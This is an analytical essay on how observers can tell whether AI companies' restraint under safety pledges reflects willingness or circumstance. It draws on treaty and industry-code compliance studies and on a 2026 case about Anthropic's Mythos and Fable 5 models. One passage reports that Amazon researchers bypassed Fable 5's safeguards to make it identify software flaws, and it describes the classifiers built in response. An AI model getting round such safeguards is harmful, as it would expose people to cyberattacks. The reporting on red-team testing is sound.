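The calculation so far has treated constraints as absolute, but most only make breaking the pledge more expensive. Such a constraint makes restraint weaker evidence of willingness and a breach stronger evidence against it. Suppose a model would bring in $300 million, and a company short of chips could rent enough to serve it for $240 million. Then *b* is $60 million, and if the company holds back, we learn only that *w* is at least $60 million. If it rents the chips and releases the model anyway, *w* is below $60 million, which is much more damaging than a breach would be if chips were cheap.

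Psychologists have long debated how much people's behaviour under pressure reveals about them. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, state the traditional rule that an observer should not use character to explain what the situation already explains. For example, a balloon that rises on a windy day may contain no helium. Jones and Harris (1967) gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro, telling some that the writer had chosen the side and others that a debate coach had assigned it. The second group still thought the writer partly believed the essay, though their inferences were much weaker than the first group's.

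Gilbert and Malone treat this as a logical error. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, think the students may have been reasoning quite well. The traditional rule holds only if the pressure would make everyone behave the same way, and it seldom does. When another researcher instructed university students to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% did. If people who disagree are more likely to refuse, writing the essay is some evidence that the writer agrees with it.

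Walker and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate how much. In their example, a museum visitor puts $5 in a donation jar while a stern attendant watches. Perhaps 73% of visitors would donate unwatched and 92% donate when watched. Walker and colleagues assume that situation and disposition add together in log odds, so a given pressure multiplies everyone's odds of acting by the same factor. The attendant multiplies the odds of a donation by about 4.5.

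Suppose public anger over a recent accident multiplies an AI company's odds of holding back by nine. An unwilling company's chance of holding back rises from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 50% (even odds), and a willing company's rises from 95% to over 99%. Seeing the company hold back still raises an observer's confidence that it is willing, but only from 50% to about 67%, compared with 90% if there had been no pressure.

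Companies can also face pressure not to hold back. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that AI companies' funding prevents them from slowing down. It cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years ahead. If such pressure divided the odds of holding back by nine, restraint would raise the probability of willingness to about 98%. The right number depends on the pressures in both directions, and a company under investigation for an accident may well face investors demanding a launch at the same time.

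### When safety and circumstance would each have been enough

On Monday a company's board votes to withhold a dangerous model, as the company had pledged, believing it could release the model that week. On Thursday a fire destroys the data centre that would have served it. Either event alone would have prevented the release. The pledge made no difference during the repairs, because customers would have received nothing anyway. But Monday's vote is just as strong evidence of willingness as it would have been without the fire, because the directors thought they were giving up the revenue when they voted.

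If the fire comes before the vote, the vote is nearly worthless as evidence of willingness, although the press release may be the same as if the vote had come first. "Free to act" in the model therefore has to mean that the people deciding believed they were free to act. A board that wrongly believes it has no chips sacrifices nothing by voting to wait, even if it later finds a warehouse full of them.

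Observers tend to handle these cases badly because they stop looking too soon. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1977) reports experiments in which people seemed to analyse a situation only until they had found enough causes to explain it, and then ignored or dismissed the others. They did this less when they were more motivated and the researchers confronted them with what they were doing. Someone who reads the company's safety statement first may never ask about the chips, or may dismiss the statement as a pretext if they heard about the chips before reading it.

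The second conclusion goes too far. Khemlani and Oppenheimer give the example of a man who finds his lawn wet and concludes that his new sprinklers worked overnight, then reads in the paper that it rained. He should become less confident that the sprinklers worked, but the rain is no evidence that they are broken. If rain is certain to wet the lawn and has nothing to do with the sprinklers, he should go back to what he believed before he looked outside. Similarly, an observer who began 50% confident that a company would willingly keep its pledge, and then learns that it couldn't have released its model anyway, should return to 50%. Going lower requires a further reason. For example, if the company knew it had no chips and still described the delay as a sacrifice, the observer has reason to doubt its honesty.

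One fairly simple remedy is to present the circumstances prominently. *Correspondence Bias*, a paper on measuring and correcting the tendency to infer too much about character from constrained behaviour, reports that making information about the situation easier to process helped the people most prone to the mistake. For AI companies, this might mean reporting a delay and the state of the company's chips in the same paragraph.

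### What "genuine" should mean

People who ask whether a company's restraint is genuine may be asking about its motive (whether it held back because it cared about the danger) or its disposition (whether it would still have held back if the constraint had gone away). The bounds on *w* measure disposition. They show how much a company would give up, but they don't show its motive.

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has developed the idea of a disposition in most detail, argues in *Restating the claims* (2018) that honesty takes more than telling the truth on a given occasion. An honest person would also have told it in other circumstances, even very unlikely ones, as long as the reasons for honesty still applied and nothing excused the failure. An opportunist who tells the truth because it happens to benefit him says the same words but isn't honest. Pettit also thinks a disposition can outlast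 the chance to use it. A gold-digger is still disposed to sponge off a friend who has lost all his money. By the same reasoning, a company that is reckless or careful remains so during a chip shortage.

Pettit's standard is stricter than a high *w*. He thinks honest people refuse to consider certain options, so they never calculate whether a lie would benefit them. A company with a willingness of $300 million does calculate, and would break its pledge if enough money were at stake. It would be hard to find a company of any size that wouldn't, and Pettit allows that security against someone's change of heart can be a matter of degree.

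The motive and disposition tests can give different results when a company restrains itself to protect its reputation. Suppose the executives don't care about the danger at all, but are sure that customers and recruits would punish them for breaking their word. By the motive test, their restraint isn't genuine. The result of the disposition test depends on which circumstances are supposed to change. The company would still hold back if the chips arrived and the government dropped its objections, but not if it could break the pledge in secret.

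Separating two kinds of reputational damage helps an observer infer willingness. Suppose a company holds back a dangerous model that would bring in $300 million. Releasing it would lose the company $100 million of this because customers dislike dangerous products, whether or not it had made a promise, and another $150 million because people would stop believing its promises. The first loss is an external constraint, which reduces *b* to $200 million. The second exists only because of the pledge, so it makes sense to count it as part of the company's willingness, and the observer can conclude that *w* is at least $200 million. But fear of losing its credibility accounts for $150 million of that. Only the other $50 million has to come from something else, such as concern about the danger, and the observer could count on only that $50 million if the company could use the model secretly in its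 own offices.

Anthropic has faced suspicions of this kind. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported in June 2026 that the company had recently declined to release a model called Mythos, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had then called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics saw business strategy in such announcements. They may be right about the motive, but a company can be strategic and still dependable. The more useful question for outsiders is what happens when the strategy no longer pays. Anthropic completed its share sale in November, raising $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, so any restraint meant to impress buyers before that sale has lost its original purpose. (It hasn't lost every commercial purpose, since the company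 still has a share price to look after.)

There is a serious case for ignoring motives altogether. Someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack will not be comforted to learn that the company that released the model meant well, and would have no reason to care if the company had instead held back out of vanity. Several philosophers of trust would broadly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes "risk-assessment" theories, on which people are trustworthy if they are willing, for whatever reason, to do what others rely on them to do. Margaret Urban Walker allows that a trustworthy person may be motivated by fear of penalties. Katherine Hawley goes further, requiring only that people act in line with their commitments, "regardless of motive". Taken literally, Hawley's test is close to what this field calls compliance, and a company that kept its pledge only because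 it had no chips would pass.

The usual reply is that a bad motive can make reliable behaviour worth less than it seems. The encyclopedia gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. They would object partly on moral grounds, even if he never treated anyone badly, and partly on practical grounds, because he would presumably stop treating them well if he stopped daydreaming about them.

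Suppose two AI companies have each held back five times while free to act, one to protect its reputation and the other because it feared the danger. Their records are identical, so an observer who looks only at reliability will trust them equally. If public opinion then turns and voters begin to see a pause as weakness in the race with China, the first company loses its reason to hold back, but the second still has its own. If instead a new internal study makes the danger look small, the second company may go ahead while the first, still worried about the headlines, waits. Even a company with a good motive can give in to some kinds of pressure, but knowing its motive helps an observer predict which kinds.

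This reply shares much with the view that only reliability matters, because it values motive as a clue to future conduct and not for its own sake. That seems the right way to treat motive when judging pledges. The reply also suggests a way to infer motives without trusting anyone's account of their own, by finding cases where different motives would lead to different conduct. A company that gives up something valuable where nobody will notice probably isn't doing it for its reputation. Such cases rarely appear in the public record because they tend to go unnoticed.

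### Why old episodes lose weight

Willingness can change. Pettit notes that a disposition may protect others on one occasion without being stable enough to protect them later. A company's disposition is less stable than most people's, because leaders with scruples can leave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points to the departures of key staff from OpenAI in 2024, and argues that when a company's internal safety governance fails, no outside mechanism takes over.

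A company's finances can shift *w* as well as *b*. A company with a year's cash in the bank can afford to give up $300 million for safety, but the same people might not do it if payroll were due. Taking on large fixed commitments, as Anthropic did with its compute agreements, could therefore lower a company's willingness, and raising $81 billion could increase it, even if concern for safety there hasn't changed.

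A company's willingness to hold back can rise or fall with its beliefs about risk. Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it couldn't build AI safely, so its willingness to stop should jump if it becomes pessimistic. Likewise, a company that grows more confident in its safeguards will give up less to avoid the same model, perhaps with good reason.

The pledge may change too. *Silent Revision* reproduces a passage from the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in which the company committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. The second version replaced this with a commitment to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. This rewrite isn't a breach, so it sets no upper limit on *w*. But evidence that a company would pay a certain amount to keep the first promise doesn't automatically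 apply to the second.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a record of restraint can lose its value as evidence. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a company is willing, after watching it hold back when it was free not to. Suppose also that each year there is a 30% chance of an upheaval, such as a new chief executive or a financial crisis, that makes the record irrelevant and returns the observer's confidence to 50%. Without new evidence, the observer should be about 78% sure after one year, 70% after two and 64% after three. The 30% is a guess, and it may be too low for an industry in which companies replace their models every few months.

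The bounds need dates for the same reason. If a company gave up $400 million to keep a pledge in 2024, then broke a similar one in 2026 rather than give up $100 million, no single value of *w* fits both episodes. Its willingness may have fallen, or the observer may have got one of the two figures wrong, perhaps by missing a constraint in 2024 such as a chip shortage. Checking for an error first makes sense because a shortage is easier to document than a change in willingness.

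## How researchers separated willingness from circumstance in treaties and industry codes

By the early 1990s, researchers who studied treaties had noticed that governments mostly kept them, even though other governments seldom punished those that didn't. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argued that most treaties require governments to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. If so, a high rate of compliance reveals little about what governments would sacrifice to keep their word.

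"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" warns against inferring from high compliance that treaties need little enforcement. It gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts at home and 15 in a district that still funds its music program. Both districts' orchestras make very few, although hers rehearse 75% less than they used to, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that can't rehearse choose easier music, and she never checked whether they were playing Haydn or the more difficult Mahler. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

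### The depth of an agreement

The treaty equivalent of musical difficulty is *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement requires its members to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so the researchers suggest estimating it roughly from either the situation when the members signed or a continuation of the trend before that.

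The choice of baseline can determine whether a promise has any depth. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, its emissions have been falling by five tonnes a year, and it promises to reach 80 tonnes in four years. The promise has a depth of 20 tonnes relative to emissions at signing, but no depth relative to the trend, which would bring emissions to 80 tonnes anyway.

A company gives up nothing by keeping a pledge with no depth, so its record shows nothing about its willingness, even after ten years.

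Downs and colleagues found little depth in many famous agreements. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles froze launchers at their existing numbers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union was free to finish those it had started. The next treaty, SALT II, cut launchers but let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before countries had ratified it.

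The START treaty looks much deeper, cutting nuclear warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count it because the baseline comes from the Soviet Union, which soon ceased to exist. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

They were arguing against what they call the managerial school, whose leading members included Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) hold that nobody can verify how well countries comply in general. Researchers therefore start by assuming either that countries usually comply or that they cheat whenever it benefits them. When countries do fall short, the managerial school usually blames vague wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside their control. It considers punishment costly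 and mostly irrelevant, and instead recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

The two camps largely agree on how often countries comply, but disagree about what would happen if treaties required more. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. The deeper the cut, the more each country could gain by cheating, so the threatened punishment has to grow too. Threatening to bring back high tariffs for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to bring them back forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. On this view, governments get by without much punishment because they avoid the agreements that would need it.

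Their evidence for the link between depth and punishment is weaker than their reasoning. They cite world trade rules and European integration, where enforcement became stronger as the commitments deepened, but these are a few cases they chose themselves. They also accept that cooperation may work differently in different fields, and that a shallow treaty can still do a lot of good.

The managerial school warns that a breach may not reflect unwillingness. A company that promises an outside audit by June may miss the date because no qualified auditor was free. This matters much less for promises not to do something, such as release a model, because a company is always able to hold a model back. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that for governments too, a lack of technical capacity is a weaker excuse when a rule only requires them to refrain.

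### Who signs: the dispute over the IMF

Simmons also tried to measure how much Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty changes governments' behaviour. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. They are tempted to break this promise when foreign currency runs short. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF seldom punishes violations.

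Simmons compared countries that had accepted Article VIII with those that had not, using data on 133 countries over an average of 20 years each. Her regression controlled for economic growth, the balance of payments, reserves and other conditions that push governments towards restrictions. A country that had not accepted the article had an 87% probability of imposing restrictions, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had. This gap of 18 percentage points widened to about 27 two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared after six. She argued that the gap came from concern for reputation, because governments that had accepted the article knew investors would hold a breach against them.

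The two groups might also have differed in ways that Simmons's economic data didn't capture. A government that believes in open markets is more likely to accept the article and to avoid restrictions, and it would probably avoid them even if it hadn't accepted the article. Simmons acknowledged in a footnote that countries don't accept the article at random, but she did not correct for this.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to look at what countries did before they signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. In those last years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. This was partly the IMF's doing, because it preferred members to remove their restrictions first and only then urged them to sign. The treaty therefore *screened*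 countries, in von Stein's term, by admitting mainly those that were already complying.

To find out whether it also constrained them, she estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signatory imposes restrictions, and one for whether a non-signatory does. She allowed for unmeasured factors, such as a government's commitment to liberal policies, that could influence both signing and restrictions. Signing lowered the probability of new restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its old ones, but made almost no difference from the second year on.

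Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that intends to comply when it signs may later be tempted to break the treaty, and having signed may stop it from doing so. They also thought the treaty could have caused the early reforms, if governments made them because they planned to sign. Von Stein had considered this and found it unlikely, partly because countries complied best in the year they signed and less well afterwards.

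Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors were distributed, and one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the estimates unreliable. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for selection and kept the rest of her model, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the difference between the two studies' results came from other choices, particularly how each handled the passage of time.

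They then tried matching. For each country that signed, they looked for a six-year stretch from another country, or from the same one long before it signed, with a similar economy and the same record of restrictions over the first four years. They also matched on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system, two signs of political will. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signings, using a pool of 1,634 possible comparisons. Signing lowered the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing and by 24.2 points the year after, though with wide margins of error.

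Simmons and Hopkins concede that matching can't account for differences that nobody measured. Matching also meant dropping about a third of the signings. In the pairs they describe, the signatories had hardly reformed beforehand (70.5% had restrictions four years earlier and 65.9% just before signing). The estimate is therefore most informative about the countries in which screening was least visible.

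Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, re-examined the question using a model that allows for unmeasured factors but makes looser assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides had been right, since countries selected themselves into the treaty and signing also constrained them. They found that the constraint was weaker than Simmons had thought but lasted longer.

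| Study | How it compared signatories with others | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression on measured economic conditions | 18 points; about 27 at its peak |
| von Stein | Model that allows for unmeasured reasons to sign | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching on behaviour and conditions before signing | 17.7 points in the year of signing; 24.2 in the next |
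| Braumoeller and colleagues | Looser model that allows for unmeasured reasons to sign | 5.9 points on average, lasting at least ten years |

Signing probably restrained some governments, since researchers found some effect with every method. But their estimates for the same clause of the same treaty range from about 6 to 27 points, even with three decades of public data on more than 100 countries, so a precise figure for AI pledges is unlikely.

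Joining is also evidence of willingness when screening makes it hard to join. A country usually had to give up its restrictions before the IMF would encourage it to accept Article VIII, which kept out governments that weren't committed. The 2023 White House pledges had no such requirement. A company could sign first and decide later how much to change, so its signature was weaker evidence of willingness than a government's acceptance of Article VIII.

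### Kyoto and the collapse of Soviet industry

Countries can also keep a promise because of unrelated events. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, mostly by reference to their 1990 emissions. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, much of its heavy industry shut down, and emissions in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours fell far below the 1990 level before anyone agreed to the protocol. Their limits didn't fall to match, so these countries received far more emission allowances than they needed, a surplus that critics called "hot air".

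Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final figures to show that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, had emitted more than their limits and made up the difference through the protocol's flexibility mechanisms, which let countries buy allowances or pay for reductions elsewhere. The 36 countries beat their combined target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Hot air, the surplus allowances that former Eastern bloc countries held because their economies had shrunk after 1990, came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year.

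The Soviet collapse therefore accounts for over 90% of the margin. Without the hot air, the group would still have met its target with 0.2 billion tonnes to spare, so the collapse doesn't fully explain compliance. The 2008 financial crisis must explain part of what remains, since it cut industrial output during the years that counted toward the target, but emission totals alone aren't enough to determine how much.

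Selection also helped the group meet its target. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including these two countries would have reduced the margin by about 1 billion tonnes a year. The group would still have met its target if it had only lost the hot air or only included the two countries. If the effects simply add up, though, both changes together would have made it miss by 0.8 billion tonnes a year.

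Tradable allowances also make willingness harder to infer, because they cap the cost of keeping a promise. Suppose a country is 10 million tonnes over its limit. Cutting those emissions at home would cost €40 a tonne, but a glut of allowances lets it buy them for €5 a tonne instead. Its compliance shows that it would pay at least €50 million, but not whether it would have paid €400 million. AI pledges can have easier substitutes too. If a company can satisfy a pledge by either delaying a model or adding a filter to it, it will look equally compliant either way, so an observer should infer only that it was willing to accept the less burdensome option.

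### Industry codes

Industry codes are closer to AI pledges than treaties are, because the members are companies and the promises have little legal force. The American chemical industry adopted one, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members of the industry's main trade association had to sign the code's principles on safety and pollution, but at first the association did not punish members that ignored them.

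King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They could do so because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much pollution to expect from a factory given its size and line of business. They then measured how far each company was above or below that figure, and how quickly it improved.

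Members were dirtier than comparable companies, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members. Because pollution was falling across the industry, a report on the members alone could have made the programme look like a success. If members had cut their releases by 30% and non-members by 35% (invented figures), the 30% figure would have been accurate but would not have shown whether the code had any effect.

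The study understates Responsible Care's effect if the code pushed the whole industry to improve, perhaps because customers began to expect it of everyone. In that case, non-members improved partly because of the code. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that members were keeping an expensive promise that non-members had avoided.

The 33/50 programme shows how much a pledge's apparent success can depend on its baseline year. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It measured the cuts from 1988, so companies could count reductions they had made up to three years before the invitation. The programme reached its final goal a year early.

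Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared participants with companies that had declined to join, allowed for differences in who chose to take part, and credited the programme with a significant reduction. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, also controlled for the decline already under way before 1991 and found no significant effect of taking part. Some of the decline was required by law, because two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and companies had to phase them out.

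### Which designs work for AI companies

Observers can use earlier trends as a baseline for AI companies, as the second 33/50 study did, but the trends are short and change quickly. Suppose a company has released a new frontier model every four months on average, makes a pledge, and then takes seven months to release the next one. The extra three months could be restraint, but if the earlier gaps ranged from two months to six, a gap of seven is barely unusual. The problem with START also arises, because a company's earlier releases are a poor guide to what it would have done without the pledge if it has since doubled its staff or lost its chip supplier.

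The baseline also has to start early enough. In September 2026, shortly before they signed the White House Accord, which requires outside assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in embedded evaluators. An observer who measures from the day before they signed would give the Accord no credit for those promises, while one who measures from the spring would give it full credit. Von Stein and Simmons disagreed about this kind of early reform, and the dates alone didn't settle the disagreement. Recording practice at several dates at least allows for both interpretations.

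Checking the timing of shocks probably carries over best, because it can work with a single company. Kyoto can't have caused a collapse in emissions that came before it. Likewise, if a company stopped work on a model in April and announced a safety pause in June, the pause didn't stop the work. The end of a shock is even more useful, because if a chip shortage ends on a known date and the company still holds its model back, the shortage no longer explains the delay. But shocks that overlap with a pledge, as the financial crisis did with Kyoto, are much harder to separate from it.

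Comparing signatories with non-signatories works worst. Simmons and Hopkins found a match for only about two-thirds of their signatories, even with more than 1,600 candidates. The White House Accord left few comparable American companies outside it, and the leading Chinese companies differ from its signatories in their chips, laws and customers. Suppose that, among nine comparable companies, five of the six signatories held back a dangerous model but only one of the three non-signatories did. If signing made no difference and the six companies that held back were a random draw from the nine, a split at least this favourable to the signatories would still occur 23% of the time. The companies also compete. When signatories slow down, a non-signatory may speed up to take their customers, or relax because it is no longer so far behind, so researchers can't tell from its behaviour what the signatories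 would have done without the pledge.

When there are too few companies to compare, researchers can compare models within one company. If the company delays models that its pledge covers but releases equally valuable ones that fall just below the danger threshold, the pledge is a more likely explanation than a general chip shortage, which would delay both. The comparison fails if the company adjusts its tests to put a model on the side of the threshold it prefers.

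Secrecy is the harder obstacle, since all of these studies relied on public records. The IMF published which countries had restrictions, and the law required factories to report their pollution. AI companies publish no comparable list of finished models, planned training runs or idle chips. An AI company can also shape its own baseline, which Russia could not. Russia didn't close its factories to earn allowances, but an AI company can announce a November training run that its engineers never expected to start before January, then call the difference a safety delay.

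## Models held back: safety, shortage of computing power or government order

How much a company gives up by holding a model back depends largely on how many of its chips are idle.

Suppose releasing a new model would earn a company $100 million a month. If the company has spare chips, it gives up $100 million for each month it waits. If all its chips are busy, it would have to take some away from existing products, where they earn $90 million a month, so the release would bring in only $10 million more. Holding the model back for three months therefore costs $300 million with spare chips and $30 million without them. In the second case, holding back shows only that the company is willing to give up at least $30 million.

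The cost of waiting also changes as engineers make the model cheaper to run. If they halve the number of chips it needs, releasing it displaces $45 million of existing sales, and waiting costs $55 million a month. Holding the model back can therefore cost almost nothing in April and quite a lot by June, even if the company buys no more chips.

A shortage doesn't force a company to keep a model off the market, though. The company can raise the price until demand fits the chips it has, or cap how much each customer may use. A shortage therefore explains high prices and tight limits better than it explains a refusal to sell. (It can explain some refusals, because customers resent a service that is overpriced or keeps failing, and a company may prefer to wait.)

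Within four months in 2026, customers lacked access to one family of Anthropic models for several reasons. The case is a good test of how well outsiders can tell such reasons apart.

### Two reasons for restricting Mythos

The public learned of Claude Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a searchable data store. One was a draft announcement of a model that the company had finished training. In it, Anthropic warned that the model was far ahead of any other at cyberattacks, and said that it planned to give defenders early access and that the model was not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the drafts as saying that the model was "very expensive for us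 to serve" and that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

Only the first reason remained in the official announcement on 7 April. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class to everyone. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

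Sceptics soon revived the second explanation, a shortage of computing power. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not have enough for a wide release. On 7 May, Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the accusation had grown louder, partly because outside analysts doubted that Mythos was as large an advance as Anthropic had claimed, and partly because Anthropic's services had become known for reliability problems. Anthropic replied that it had held the model back purely for safety. Amodei denied that computing power was the reason and said Mythos used a very small share of the company's total.

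The claim about compute comes from Anthropic's own drafts, which are better evidence than the sceptics' suspicions because the company wrote them before anyone had accused it of anything. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that Anthropic's annualized sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products were failing more often because it couldn't add servers fast enough. Anthropic called the leaked files early drafts, so making the model more efficient may never have been a firm condition for release, but the drafts are still hard to reconcile with safety being the only motive.

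Amodei's denial relies on a figure that outsiders can't check. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't settle the question, because with only about 50 organisations using it, Mythos would have taken a small share of Anthropic's compute whatever the reason for the restriction. If those organisations used 1% of the company's chips and a general release had multiplied demand by 40, Mythos would have needed 40% of the chips. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the share that a general release would have taken, which is the figure needed to assess the denial.

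Amodei has also said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. It probably did, but the size of the loss depends on whether Anthropic's chips were busy with other work, which is unknown. Nine weeks passed between the April announcement and the first general release of a model in this class. At the invented rates above, that delay would cost a company about $20 million if its chips were busy and $200 million if they weren't.

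### Fable 5 and the export directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model in the family in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with new classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only the Glasswing partners could use it.

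On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release". Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

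The two statements are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic spent the weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with governments and outside firms, so they must have existed in some form on 2 June. In the earlier statement, Anthropic said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. It then released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered strong but admitted were imprecise, including one that diverted most questions about biology and chemistry. It said it had accepted the imprecision to release the model sooner. So Anthropic may have lowered its standard for convenience but not for safety, although outsiders can't rule out that commercial pressure lowered both.

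Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale for three days. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export control directive it received on 12 June required it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the government's use of export controls.

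Fable 5 stayed off the market until 1 July because of a government order, so its absence shows nothing about Anthropic's willingness to withhold a dangerous model. This is a rare case in which outsiders know what the company would almost certainly have done without the order. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with recalling the model over such a narrow finding, so it would most likely have kept selling it.

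The order also does not show that Fable 5 was dangerous. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in the company's own tests, weaker models could find the same flaws. But White House officials suggested that Anthropic's leaders were being casual about legitimate national security concerns, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and when Axios (2026) asked President Trump whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe". A government can have several reasons at once for ordering a model off the market, as a company can for holding one back.

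Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had already accepted many false alarms at the June launch, when no order required it to, which is some evidence of willingness. The July classifier burdened users similarly, but it is much weaker evidence because Anthropic had to satisfy the government before it could sell the model again.

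### What each explanation predicts

A company might withhold a model because of safety concerns, a shortage of computing power or a government order, and each reason should leave different traces in the public record.

| Evidence | Safety | Compute shortage | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | No particular change | High at first, lower once the model is cheaper to run | No particular change |
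| Usage limits | On who may use the model and for what | On how much each customer may use | On whoever the order covers, however little they use |
| New chips | Make no difference | Release follows soon after they arrive | Make no difference |
| Order of access | Vetted users and defenders first | Customers who pay most first | Users the government approves first |
| Timing of release | After better safeguards | After more capacity or a more efficient model | After the order ends |

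The government order is easy to identify as a cause. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both became unavailable on the evening the order arrived, for reasons unrelated to price or capacity. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It is much harder to tell whether a company held a model back for safety or because it lacked computing power.

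Prices suggest that the cost of running Mythos Preview was part of the reason Anthropic held it back. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, which is 60% less. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) puts this at twice the price of Opus 4.8, so Mythos Preview had cost five times as much as Opus 4.8. The drop would fit the plan in Anthropic's leaked drafts, which was to make the model more efficient before releasing it widely. But companies cut their costs for many reasons, and some of the April price may have been profit.

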